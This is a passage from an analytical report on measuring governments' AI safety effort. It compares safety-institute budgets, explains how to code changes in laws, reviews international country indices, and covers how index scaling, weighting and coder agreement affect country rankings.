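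Stanford HAI's spending figures show how much a comparison can depend on which kinds of spending are counted. They put AI-related public investment from 2013 to 2024 at about $20.4 billion in the United States and $3.7 billion in Europe, a ratio of more than five to one. But $15.9 billion of the American total is grants, and the European total excludes grants because comparable data are not available. For contracts alone, the United States spent $3.9 billion and Europe $3.7 billion.

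Even those two amounts are not fully comparable, because the American figure records obligations, while the European one often records the maximum value of a long-term purchasing agreement, which actual spending may never reach. Stanford HAI therefore presents the two regions separately.

Neither series separates safety from other uses of AI. The Department of Defense accounts for 73% of American AI spending through contracts and similar agreements. The Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation, which both fund research, together account for about 79% of AI grants in 2024. Some of this money may support safety research, but an observer would have to read the individual awards to find out how much.

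The budgets of AI safety institutes are a closer measure of government effort on AI safety. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports figures collected in October 2024. They can be the first point in a time series but should not be read as budgets for 2026.

| Body | Reported funding | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, AI Safety Institute | £100 million | The period until 2030 |
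| United States, AI Safety Institute | $10 million | 2024/2025 |
| European Union, AI Office | €46.5 million | Setup |
| Canada, AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | No period given |
| Singapore, Digital Trust Centre | $37 million | Setup in 2022; later funding unclear |
| Japan and France | Unclear | Unclear |

Ranking these bodies by funding would make little sense because the figures are not directly comparable. The Canadian amount came from a speech by the deputy prime minister in April 2024, and there was no public news of the institute's work when Araujo and colleagues wrote, so it should be recorded as an announcement. Singapore funded its centre in 2022 but designated it as an AI safety institute only in 2024, so counting the whole sum as safety spending in 2022 would backdate the policy by two years. The European AI Office regulates the entire AI market and has one unit for AI safety,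 so only part of its setup money is comparable with the other bodies' funding.

The American institute's $10 million was also less than 0.2% of general AI spending, which Stanford HAI's figures for 2024 add up to about $5.9 billion in grants, contracts and other agreements. This percentage is not the safety share of American spending, since other agencies can fund safety research too.

The budgets of the British and American institutes illustrate how to adjust for prices and the size of the economy. Suppose Britain spends its £100 million in equal parts over the seven years from 2024 to 2030, or £14.3 million a year. At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, that is about $18.6 million a year, just under twice the American budget. But if prices rise by 3% a year, later payments will buy less, and the average payment will be worth about £13.1 million in 2024 prices.

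Prabhakar and colleagues put the size of the British economy in 2025 at about £3.03 trillion and that of the American economy at $30.5–30.8 trillion. The British institute gets about £4.30 for every million pounds of national output. If the American institute's $10 million covers one year, it gets about 33 cents for every million dollars, and Britain's effort by this measure is about 13 times as large. Each share is calculated in a single currency, so the exchange rate does not affect the comparison.

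The result depends heavily on when the money is assumed to have been spent. If Britain spent the whole £100 million within two years, the ratio for those years would be about 50. Until annual accounts are available, an observer can't know the timing and should give a range.

It is also debatable whether to adjust budgets for a country's size at all. A budget's share of national output is a good measure of how much a government is willing to give up for safety. The absolute budget is more useful for judging what an institute can do, because testing a frontier model costs about the same in a small country as in a large one, and researchers with the right skills can often work abroad. A record should therefore include both figures.

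### Institutions and staff

The number of AI safety institutes is no better a guide than the number of laws. Araujo and colleagues describe the first British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. A record based on these features would treat the European AI Office differently, since it can regulate. It would also leave out or flag the Chinese AI Safety Network, which appeared to have little government involvement in 2024. Proposed institutes, such as the one in India's AI guidelines of November 2025, should be recorded as proposals with zero staff and zero budget.

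Staff numbers need no currency conversion and show more directly than budgets do what a body can do. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues reported dozens of researchers at the British institute and around a dozen staff at the American one. Both counts are rough, and the first covers only researchers while the second covers all staff. A usable record would date each count and separate authorised posts from filled ones, and technical staff from other staff. It would also list employees on loan from companies or universities separately, because they may leave when the loan ends.

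### A record that can fall

Stanford HAI's national totals for 2016 to 2025 count laws passed, so repealing a law doesn't lower them. A drop in the annual count means only that legislatures passed fewer new laws that year, and earlier laws may still apply.

Its count of American federal regulations rose from one in 2016 to 58 in 2025, but the count includes an order that withdrew a safety policy. That order, one of 28 from the Executive Office of the President in 2025, replaced President Biden's order on AI safety and directed agencies to suspend or rescind conflicting actions taken under it. The count also includes an export rule from 2025 that lasted only until May.

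To avoid this, an observer can record which provisions apply on each date. Each provision needs an adoption date, the date it starts to apply and, where relevant, an end date. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend creating a new version of the portfolio after each change and keeping the old one, with a full review every year and an extra one after major changes. They don't say how to code each type of event, but the following rules are consistent with their approach.

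| Event | What the coder does | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Ends the old version on the day the change applies and scores the new text, which may be weaker | Counting the amendment as another law |
| Delay | Keeps the adoption date and moves the date from which the duty applies | Treating an adopted duty as one already in force |
| Repeal | Ends the provision on the date of repeal and keeps its history | Deleting the entry, or counting the repeal as new effort |
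| Renaming | Keeps the same entry and adds the new name; rescores if the mandate, powers or budget changed | Recording a closure and a new institution |
| Non-renewal | Ends a temporary law or budget on its last day unless there is evidence of renewal | Carrying the last known value forward |

In a hypothetical example, a country's incident-reporting policy is scored 0 if absent, 1 if reporting is voluntary, 2 if it is mandatory for some developers and 3 if it is mandatory for all.

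| Year | Event | Documents issued so far | Adopted level | Level in force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | An agency publishes voluntary guidance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | Parliament requires all developers to report from July 2025 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2025 | In May, parliament postpones the duty until 2027 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2026 | Parliament limits the duty to the largest developers, and the agency withdraws its guidance | 5 | 2 | 0 |

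The number of documents is highest in 2026, when no reporting policy is in force. The adopted level is also useful, because developers may prepare for a duty before it applies. But repeated delays should reduce confidence that the duty will ever apply.

Coders should record provisions instead of whole laws, because parts of the same law can take effect at different times. The AI Act's ban on certain practices applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The European Union has since revised the schedule for several duties for high-risk systems.

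The British institute is a good test of the rule on renaming. It began as the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November, and has been the AI Security Institute since February 2025. A database that matched institutions by name would wrongly show four bodies created and three closed. The last change also narrowed the institute's public mandate to serious security risks, so the coder should keep one entry but score the mandate again.

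The expiry of a temporary programme is the easiest change to miss, because governments rarely announce it and the budget line simply doesn't appear the following year. Coders should put the end date of every temporary programme in a calendar and check for a renewal on that date. If they can't tell whether the programme was renewed, it is better to enter "not scorable" than to repeat last year's value.

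A change in method can look like a change in policy. Stanford HAI warns that its figures for laws may differ from those in the 2025 edition because the method has changed. Combining the two editions into one series might therefore show a rise or fall that never happened. Applying the new method to all the earlier years solves this problem. The record should also keep the date of an event separate from the date a coder found it, so that a 2024 law found in 2026 counts from 2024.

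### Languages and levels of government

A search in English favours countries that publish in English. Translation doesn't fully solve this, because lawmakers in different countries use different terms. China's rules on "deep synthesis", for example, concern AI-generated media, but a search for the Chinese equivalent of "artificial intelligence" might not be the best way to find them. Prabhakar and colleagues require evaluators to read implementing guidance in the original language or use a documented translation, and to record their search terms. Another researcher can then check whether a gap in the record means that the country has no such policy or that the search missed it.

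State and local laws are too numerous to leave out without explanation. American states passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025 by Stanford HAI's count, compared with 11 for the national legislatures of the G20, although the two searches used different rules. It seems best to publish a national record and a separate one for each state, and to explain any weights used to combine them. Population is a sensible weight for a law that protects chatbot users, but for a law on frontier developers, it matters more where the developers are based.

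### Coding by language models

Reading thousands of legal documents takes a lot of work, so several projects use language models for it. Ria's *AI Regulation Map* describes a website that scores 196 countries on five dimensions and automatically updates the scores every month. Ria, a software engineer who started the project as coursework, acknowledges having no policy experience and asks for feedback, particularly on the scoring method. The data are open and earlier versions remain available, so users can at least see when a score changed.

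If the operator switches to a newer language model, a country's score can change even though its laws have not, and readers may not be able to see why. To detect this, the operator could give both models the same fixed set of old documents and compare the answers before publishing new scores.

According to CSET, the researchers who classified AGORA's documents first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950. A test on six documents can reveal obvious problems but can't establish a low error rate. If a model answered one yes-or-no question correctly for all six, its true error rate on that question could still be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level and assuming that the six were a random sample. The researchers asked many questions about each document, which gives them more data, but errors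 within a document are likely to be related.

Some errors became apparent only in the results. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* notes that the model misapplied the category "governance failure", which appeared to be among the risks that the documents covered most, and tells readers to disregard that finding. Adding documents doesn't reduce this kind of error, because the model repeats it in every similar document.

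Records of rare provisions are especially prone to error. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 documents contain a rule on AI systems that evade human control, and that a model finds all 20 but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 69 documents in total, and 49 of them (71%) would be mistakes, even though its overall accuracy would be about 95%. This matters for AI safety because rules about the most severe risks are often rare.

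*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) combines scoring rubrics with feedback from subject experts and computational checks. It also benchmarks general-purpose models against models trained on the subject and calibrated to the rubrics. This should make scoring faster and more consistent. But two models that agree may be making the same mistake, so the benchmark can be no more reliable than the expert judgments behind it. A sensible compromise is to have a model search for relevant provisions and a person check every passage that would change a score, along with a random sample of the documents in which the model found nothing.

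## What do the existing country indices measure, and what have they found?

Several organisations have used records of this kind to compare countries. Most publish a composite index, which is one score calculated from many indicators, and the rankings can differ widely. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) ranks Norway first of 135 countries and the United States 27th. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) ranks the United States first of 40 countries and Norway 28th.

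These results are compatible because the two indices measure different things. Norway scores well in Adams and colleagues' index because it has policies on many aspects of AI and strong public institutions in general. In the *Global Index for AI Safety*, countries score higher for having safety institutes, doing safety research and participating in international safety agreements. In early 2025, Norway had no safety institute and had signed neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the statement from the next summit, in Seoul.

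Two other rankings focus less on safety. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, measures how well prepared governments are to use AI, particularly in public services, so a country could rank near the top without requiring any safety tests. The OECD.AI Index follows the OECD's principles on AI. Many of their recommendations to governments concern general AI policy, such as investing in AI research, building up data and computing resources, and preparing workers for new jobs.

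### Makers and evidence

The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa produces the index with the widest coverage, with public funding from Canada and Britain. Adams and colleagues take a human rights approach, based partly on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. Researchers in each country filled in questionnaires with up to 382 questions about what happened there between 1 November 2023 and 30 September 2025, and a separate team reviewed the answers.

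Of the 38 indicators, 17 cover government policy on subjects such as transparency, children's rights, the environment and safety. Five cover civil society organisations, and 15 use other organisations' data on background conditions, such as the rule of law. The remaining indicator records whether the government uses AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, such as mass biometric surveillance.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is the most recent assessment and focuses on non-military frontier AI. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme that produced it. The report examines the governance readiness of 24 countries, meaning how far they have the documented arrangements needed to deal with AI risks. Thirteen are high-income countries, eight are upper-middle-income and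 three are poorer.

Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country and used the answers to place it in one of five tiers (S, A, B, C and D, from highest to lowest) on each of 22 indicators. The World Internet Conference doesn't combine the tiers into a country score and asks readers not to treat the results as a ranking. Laws and institutions count if they existed on 31 August 2026, and actions such as investigations count if they took place between January 2024 and that date.

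*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares 40 countries on 43 indicators, mostly with data up to 2024. Its four pillars are AI development, governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. It scores AI development because its guiding principle is that a country's governance should match its level of AI development.

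The *Global Index for AI Safety*, published in February 2025, uses the AGILE approach to assess AI safety. Its 12 dimensions include cybersecurity, AI incidents, safety institutions, laws, research papers, patents, international participation and planning for existential risk. Zeng wrote its introduction, so three of these four assessments share a leading author and are not fully independent.

The indices also differ in which laws they count. The World Internet Conference counts state and provincial laws, so California's SB 53 can improve the American result. Adams and colleagues count only national or federal frameworks and international ones that are binding in the country, which excludes SB 53. On some indicators, they accept the European Union's general data protection law as evidence for its member states, whereas the World Internet Conference excludes general data protection and cybersecurity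 rules that don't explicitly address AI.

Missing evidence lowers a country's tier in the World Internet Conference assessment. Its researchers enter "no" whenever they find nothing in the sources they searched, although they warn that an arrangement may exist but be hard to find. Prabhakar and colleagues would instead enter "not scorable" where a search can't determine the answer.

### From evidence to a tier

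The World Internet Conference publishes the conditions for every tier, so readers can check what each rule rewards. Indicator 1.1 has ten questions on laws, policies and ethical rules.

Six of the questions are about rules. Five ask whether the country has a binding AI law that applies across sectors, binding duties for general-purpose or generative models, state-level AI rules, binding AI rules for a particular sector, and legal provisions on AI-generated content. The sixth covers AI legislation that is not yet in force, imposes no legal obligations, or is still before the legislature. Two more cover national strategies and ethical principles. The last two ask whether an authority has issued a penalty, ban or other decision about a specific AI product, and whether it has opened an investigation or held a regulatory meeting about one.

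Suppose country X has a national strategy, ethical principles and a comprehensive binding law that covers general-purpose models and AI-generated content. Its authorities have not yet investigated or penalised anyone. Country Y has a bill before its legislature, and an official has held one regulatory meeting about an AI product.

| Tier | Conditions for indicator 1.1 | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|---|
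| S | A cross-sector law, duties for general-purpose or generative models, provisions on AI-generated content, a strategy, ethical principles, and a decision about a specific product | Fails: no decision | Fails: no law in force |
| A | At least one of the six kinds of rule, and at least one decision, investigation or meeting about a specific product | Fails: no action | **Meets the conditions** |
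| B | At least one of the six kinds of rule | **Meets the conditions** | Already in tier A |
| C | A strategy and ethical principles | Already in tier B | Already in tier A |
| D | Anything less | Already in tier B | Already in tier A |

The assessors start at tier S and stop at the first tier whose conditions the country meets. They don't add up points, so X gets no credit in tier A for having more rules or stronger ones. The pending bill is enough to meet the first half of the conditions for A, and the meeting is enough for the second. Y would get an A even if it had no national strategy or ethical principles.

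The scoring rule therefore rewards a country for combining any kind of AI rule with any official action, even if the action doesn't enforce that AI rule. Y's officials can't enforce a bill, so their meeting must have relied on some other power, and the World Internet Conference also counts decisions by data protection, consumer and competition authorities. Evidence of action is useful because a law that nobody applies may achieve little, but X may have no investigations because its law took effect last month, or because companies are obeying it.

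If X then fines one company, it moves from B straight to S. If it only opens an investigation, it moves to A and joins Y.

The published results combine tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements", so the difference between A and B determines whether a country counts as having them. Y does, although its bill may never pass, and X does not. More than half of the 24 countries are in S or A on this indicator, but that share alone doesn't show how many have a comprehensive law in force. Grading the rules and the action separately would be more informative. X would then have strong rules and no recorded enforcement, and Y would have a proposal and one minor action.

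Similarly, to reach tier A for incident reporting, a country needs an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a published official record that someone has received or handled a specific incident. California has the channel and the duty, but the responsible office will not produce its own report on incidents until 2027. A country judged only on California's evidence would get a B, even if officials were handling reports diligently in private.

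### What the assessments found

According to the World Internet Conference, countries have made the most progress in building institutions and the least in assigning responsibility for what AI systems do. The percentages in this table are shares of all the tier decisions in a dimension. For example, the institutions and organisation dimension has four indicators for 24 countries, which makes 96 decisions, and 51% of them are S or A.

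| Dimension | Share in tier S or A | Most common arrangement | Least common arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 countries) | Resources and capacity within government (7) |
| Risk monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Monitoring signs of risk (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Joining international bodies and standards work (14) | Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders (7) |
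| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10) | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research and risk modelling (11) | Controlling how AI systems are deployed (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about a third of countries) | Governing data, supply chains and open-source AI (5) |

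Only five countries are in the top two tiers for each of the weakest indicators, which are deployment controls and the governance of data and supply chains. Incident reporting and the registration of AI systems have six each. The World Internet Conference concludes that the main gaps are in practical work, such as evaluating systems and responding when something goes wrong.

That conclusion is plausible, but an A is harder to get in some areas than in others. A country can get an A for standards by adopting an international standard word for word, joining the international committee on AI standards and publishing a work plan. An A for deployment controls requires an authority to have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a country where no system has needed such action can't get one. The difference between 16 countries and five therefore reflects the difficulty of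 the tests as well as the countries' priorities.

Adams and colleagues also find that commitments have spread much further than protection. Their report gives both 126 and 128 as the number of governments with some commitment to responsible AI, and both 28 and 29 as the number with independent oversight bodies, so exact counts need checking against the underlying data. Of all the possible combinations of country and policy topic, 42% have an adopted framework, and just over half of those have evidence of implementation. Scores average about 35 out of 100 and range from 75 for Norway to 4 for South Sudan. The average is 54 in Europe and 22 in Africa.

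Transparency rules are the most common and exist in 58% of countries, but only 18% have frameworks that require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems. On the topics closest to AI safety, 51% of countries have a framework on the safety and security of AI systems, and 49% have one on impact assessments. Fewer countries (36%) have frameworks on misinformation and violence involving AI. Adams and colleagues argue that governments concentrate too much on technical safeguards and neglect harms such as surveillance and harassment. They found credible evidence that 35 of the 135 governments had used AI in ways that posed unacceptable risks.

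In developing countries, the frameworks were not legally binding in 78% of the cases they covered, compared with 42% in developed countries. Peru is an exception. Its binding decree covers 13 of the index's topics and requires a human rights assessment before some high-risk uses of AI.

In the *Global Index for AI Safety*, the United States scores 76.0, the United Kingdom 74.6 and China 72.7. Scores drop sharply from 40.2 for the Netherlands, in 12th place, to 27.9 for Argentina, in 13th, then decline gradually to 15.8 for Peru, in last place. At the time, nine of the 40 countries had a national AI safety institution, and 17 had a law or a technical or policy framework related to AI safety. The index reports that no government had a strategy for existential risks from AI.

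Argentina's Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security probably doesn't belong among the nine institutions. The country's security ministry set it up to use AI against crime. Argentina appears in none of the ten international activities that the index counts, so this unit may well be why the country ranks 13th.

Zeng and colleagues place countries with scores above 60, including China, the United States and Germany, in the highest of three groups. All 40 of their countries have published a national AI strategy, so having one no longer distinguishes them. High-income countries average 58 for governance instruments, and the others average 38. The others score slightly higher on governance environment and effectiveness, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to lower exposure to AI risks and greater public acceptance of AI.

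All four assessments find that richer countries generally score higher. Several of the indicators measure things that richer countries can better afford whatever their AI policy, such as research output and cybersecurity, so the higher scores don't show that their governments care more about safety. In Adams and colleagues' index, Kosovo gets zero for AI policy and still scores 18.6 overall, almost entirely because of its background conditions.

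### Credit for other people's work

Some of the indicators give countries credit for what companies and researchers do. The World Internet Conference explicitly describes readiness as covering businesses, research institutions and the public as well as government. This affects its technical safety dimension most.

For example, one of its indicators covers red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. A country gets an A if domestic institutions have published red-team results for specific models and evaluation results for whole systems or agents. The sources include companies' own safety documents and research papers. If a company publishes red-team results and a university tests some agents, the country can get an A even if its government has done nothing.

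On safety benchmarks, a country can reach even the top tier through private work alone. It needs a benchmark and a dataset that someone maintains, participation in a joint international evaluation, and use of the benchmark or dataset by a foreign institution, all of which companies and universities can provide.

Conversely, a government without a domestic AI industry may be unable to earn the top tier, S, for disclosure or deployment controls, even if it regulates foreign developers strictly. An S for disclosure requires domestic organisations to publish transparency reports, sign safety commitments and report progress on them. An S for deployment controls requires them to publish how they restrict access to their models or systems.

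The *Global Index for AI Safety* bases 60% of its existential safety pillar on government strategy and 40% on the grades that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, gave six AI companies in 2024. It marked government strategy as absent in every country, so any differences between countries in this pillar come from the company grades and do not measure what governments did. The index assigns the United States the grades of Anthropic (D+), OpenAI (D−), xAI (F) and Meta (F). The United Kingdom gets Google DeepMind's D, although the company belongs to an American group, and China gets Zhipu AI's F. The other 37 countries have no graded company.

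The same index counts the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety published in 2023, as international participation, although individual scientists and executives signed it, not governments. Ten of the 40 countries, including Russia, Sweden and South Africa, get credit for none of the index's other nine activities.

Zeng and colleagues also count AI development itself, so a country can raise its total by doing more AI research or building up its AI industry. They include development because they want to know whether governance keeps pace with it. But by that standard, a country that speeds up development without changing its rules should score lower.

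One reason to count private work is that it is useful evidence of a country's capacity. A government can evaluate a dangerous model more quickly if the country already has skilled testers, and public funding may have helped to train them. But private work isn't policy effort unless the government required it or paid for it, so a reader interested in government effort needs a version of the results without these items. The World Internet Conference's questions are specific enough to make this possible for most indicators.

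### How far down the chain the indicators reach

Most of the indicators in these assessments measure policy effort, but the World Internet Conference and Adams and colleagues also cover implementation. The World Internet Conference distinguishes adopting a rule from implementing it, and its implementation questions require a record of an action, such as a fine, an inspection or an emergency exercise. Adams and colleagues look for oversight bodies, audits, budgets and training programmes connected with each framework. A tier or total score usually combines effort and implementation, as the example of X and Y shows, so readers need the answers to individual questions to assess each separately.

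A few questions concern the conduct of developers, where intermediate outcomes would appear. For example, the World Internet Conference asks whether domestic organisations publish records of safety testing before release and report progress on their safety commitments. A "yes" shows only that at least one organisation does so. The answers don't record change, so a country would get the same "yes" whether a company had published such records for years or had started because of a new law.

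Zeng and colleagues' fourth pillar has "effectiveness" in its name, but the findings they report under it are about public trust in AI, the share of women among AI researchers, digital inclusion, open-source models and the number of publications on governance. Although some of these are worthwhile aims, none of them shows whether AI systems cause less harm.

The AGILE Index and the *Global Index for AI Safety* both use incident counts in their pillar on the governance environment, and these counts are the closest measure of a final outcome in any of the four indices. In the *Global Index for AI Safety*, a lower score on that pillar indicates that more safety problems have been exposed. A country can therefore score higher because it has few AI users or because its press rarely reports on AI, and the index can't distinguish either of these from successful prevention.

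Adams and colleagues also measure harmful conduct by the government itself, which the other indices leave out. They reduce a country's score by 4% for one documented category of unacceptable use, rising to 10% for four or more. The Netherlands has the highest average across the five dimensions, at 77.2, but the full 10% deduction lowers its score to 69.5 and puts it fifth.

The Netherlands also has a public register of government algorithms, which makes problems easier to find. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of detection bias may count against open countries. They keep the indicator because governments are responsible for their own use of AI as well as for the rules they write. That seems right, but a country may avoid a deduction because its problems haven't come to light.

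### Change between editions

The World Internet Conference assessment is the first of a planned annual series, so it can't show a trend yet. The *Global Index for AI Safety* describes a single moment in early 2025. Only two assessments have an earlier edition for comparison.

The AGILE Index covered 14 countries in February 2024 and 40 in July 2025. Among the original 14, China and the United States swapped places, with China rising from second to first. Singapore and Canada also moved considerably. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to a more lenient approach to AI legislation, including the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI safety.

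Unlike a count of new laws, this index can fall when a government withdraws a safety policy, but the change in ranking is weak evidence. Between the editions, Zeng and colleagues increased the number of indicators from 39 to 43, added more than 20 data sources and changed how they estimate missing values. Any of these changes could reorder countries with similar scores. Most of the data also run only to 2024, but the repeal took place in January 2025, so the index seems to have no firm cutoff date and to include more recent events for at least one country. Comparing single indicators whose definitions stayed the same would be more reliable than comparing ranks.

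Adams and colleagues provide better evidence of change by comparing whether frameworks on particular topics existed in each edition, for the 130 countries in both. A country's 2024 score can't be compared with its 2026 score because the scoring method changed. The first edition recorded only whether a framework existed and whether it was binding. The second also scores its thematic breadth, budget and other details, and arranges the indicators into new dimensions. It adds background conditions directly to the score, while the first edition used them to adjust it.

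They found 306 cases in which a country had a framework on a topic it had not covered before, 203 of them in developing countries. The average developing country went from 2.5 topics to 4.7, an increase of 83% when calculated from unrounded averages. The average developed country went from 8.2 to 11.1, an increase of 35%. The gap between the two averages grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4. Developing countries had the larger percentage increase because they started from a much lower level.

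Safety and security was one of the fastest-growing topics, with about 30 countries newly covered. Ten of these were in Europe, and nine were covered because of the European Union's AI Act.

The Act has an even larger effect on the figures for binding rules. Adams and colleagues recorded 76 gains in enforceability between the editions, 67 of them in developed countries. They attribute 51 of the 76 to the AI Act and other European regulations, which they credit separately to each of the 21 member states in the index and on each relevant topic. This is reasonable for counting countries with binding protection, but as a measure of effort it counts a few EU decisions many times.

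The comparison therefore suggests that, in the period up to September 2025, many more countries wrote AI policies, mostly without legal force, and that the growth in binding rules was largely in Europe. It has no comparable data on implementation over time, because the first edition didn't measure it in the same detail.

| Assessment | Coverage | Date of evidence | Links measured | Comparison with an earlier edition |
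|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference | 24 countries, 22 indicators | To 31 August 2026 | Effort and implementation; some developer conduct; no final outcomes | None: first edition |
| Adams and colleagues | 135 countries, 38 indicators | 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025 | Effort and implementation; also background conditions and harmful government use | Existence and legal force of frameworks in 130 countries |
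| Zeng and colleagues | 40 countries, 43 indicators | Mostly to 2024; published July 2025 | Mainly effort; also AI development, incident counts and public attitudes | Ranks of 14 countries, after changes in method |
| *Global Index for AI Safety* | 40 countries, 12 dimensions | To February 2025; incidents to October 2024 | Mainly effort; also research output, company grades and incident counts | None: single snapshot |

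## How much does a country's score depend on how it is calculated?

The people who build a composite index turn evidence into a rank in several steps, and they have to make a choice at each one. Some choices hardly affect the ranking, but others can reverse the order of two countries whose laws and institutions haven't changed.

### Scaling, weighting and adding up

Indicators come in different units, such as the number of safety testers and the share of laws with penalties. Scaling puts them on a common scale, usually from 0 to 100. A common formula uses the lowest and highest values in the sample:

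score = 100 × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The index makers then give the indicators weights that add up to 1 and combine the scores. The arithmetic mean multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. The geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. For two equally weighted indicators, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their scores. In this invented example, a different country comes first under each mean.

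| Country | Laws | Testing capacity | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | **50** | 40 |
| B | 45 | 45 | 45 | **45** |

With the arithmetic mean, every point a country gains on laws makes up for a point it lacks on testing. The geometric mean lowers the score when the two are unbalanced, and gives a total of zero if either indicator is zero. The choice should depend on how the policies work. The geometric mean is more accurate if a testing law achieves nothing without people who can run the tests, while the arithmetic mean is more accurate if laws and testers each reduce harm independently.

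Most indices use the arithmetic mean, so a high score in one area can greatly raise a country's overall score. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) scores 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI. Mexico ranks 15th with 35.5 points, mainly because its policy environment score of 62 is the highest in the sample.

### Scores that change when other countries join

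If scores are scaled by the sample's lowest and highest values, a country's score can change when other countries join or leave the index. Suppose a country has 30 safety testers and the sample ranges from 10 to 50. It scores 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. The next year a country with 90 testers joins, and the first country's score drops to 25, although it still has 30 testers. On a chart of its scores, the country would appear to have halved its effort.

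The order of countries can change too. Suppose C has 50 testers and scores 50 for its laws, while D has 30 testers and scores 90 for its laws. In the original sample, C scores 100 for testers and D scores 50, so C leads with an average of 75 to D's 70. Adding the newcomer lowers their tester scores to 50 and 25. If their law scores stay the same, D now leads with an average of 57.5 to C's 50.

The AGILE Index has a version of this problem. For many of its scores, Zeng and colleagues use the sample's mean and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values are spread:

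score = 50 + 25 × (value − mean) / standard deviation

A country with a value of 60 scores 62.5 if the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 20. If weaker countries join and lower the mean to 40, the same country scores 75, assuming the standard deviation doesn't change. The sample's growth between the two editions is therefore another reason to be wary of comparing their scores.

The way Zeng and colleagues handle missing data can also create apparent progress. If a figure was available last year but not this year, they multiply last year's figure by the average growth across all countries. A country that stops publishing a figure therefore gets credit for improving at the average rate.

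The remedy is to fix the reference points in advance, as the OECD does for its climate scores. If 0 testers always scores 0 and 100 testers always scores 100, the country with 30 testers scores 30 whichever other countries are in the sample. But in AI safety there is little evidence for deciding what deserves 100. If the ceiling is too low, leading countries reach it and their later improvements don't count, while a ceiling that is too high leaves nearly every country bunched near the bottom. Fixed points also go out of date as the technology changes, and moving them means recalculating the scores for every earlier year.

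Adams and colleagues use both approaches. They score each policy topic on a fixed range of 0 to 22 points, but scale background conditions, such as the rule of law, by the lowest and highest values in the sample. Their policy scores would therefore be better for comparisons over time than their totals, if later editions keep the same scoring rules.

### What the weights do

Adams and colleagues give government policy 60% of the weight, civil society 10% and background conditions 30%. The weights come from an exercise for the first edition, in which core team members divided 100 points among the parts of the index. Civil society gets little weight partly because its influence on policy is indirect and the data on it are less comparable. These reasons are sensible, but other experts could easily have divided the points differently.

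Ethiopia and South Africa show how much the method of calculation can affect a country's score. The scores in the first three columns come from Adams and colleagues, and the last column shows the total recalculated with equal weights.

| Country | Policy | Civil society | Background conditions | Published total | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 33.6 | 0.9 | 37.0 | **31.3** | 23.8 |
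| South Africa | 10.8 | 43.7 | 62.7 | 29.7 | **39.1** |

Ethiopia ranks 73rd and South Africa 77th, but with equal weights South Africa would be more than 15 points ahead. Neither total is much use to a reader interested in government effort, who would do better to look at the policy column.

An item with a large weight may also explain little of the difference between two countries. The United States ranks 27th and China 42nd, but their policy scores are nearly equal, at 51.1 and 50.9. On policy alone they would rank 23rd and 26th. Before the deduction for unacceptable government uses of AI, the United States leads by 8.9 points. Background conditions account for 7.3 of those points, civil society for 1.5 and policy for 0.1. The deduction then lowers the American total by 7% and the Chinese total by 10%.

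China leads the United States by 64.2 to 59.2 in trust and safety, the dimension closest to AI safety. The higher overall rank of the United States mostly reflects the rule of law, data protection and similar conditions rather than stronger AI policy.

### Would another coder give the same score?

Two people can read the same law and disagree about whether it creates a duty to report incidents. Index makers can check how often this happens by having two coders answer the same questions separately. The share of matching answers is a poor measure of agreement when most answers are "no". Suppose each coder answers "yes" to 10 of 100 questions, and both say "yes" to the same 5. They also both say "no" to 85, so their answers match 90% of the time. But if each had assigned their 10 "yes" answers at random, about 82% would still have matched.

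Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond what chance would produce, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If they agree on 90% of scores and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. For scores from 1 to 5, a weighted version treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Even a high kappa doesn't prove that the scores are right, since both coders may be following the same bad instructions.

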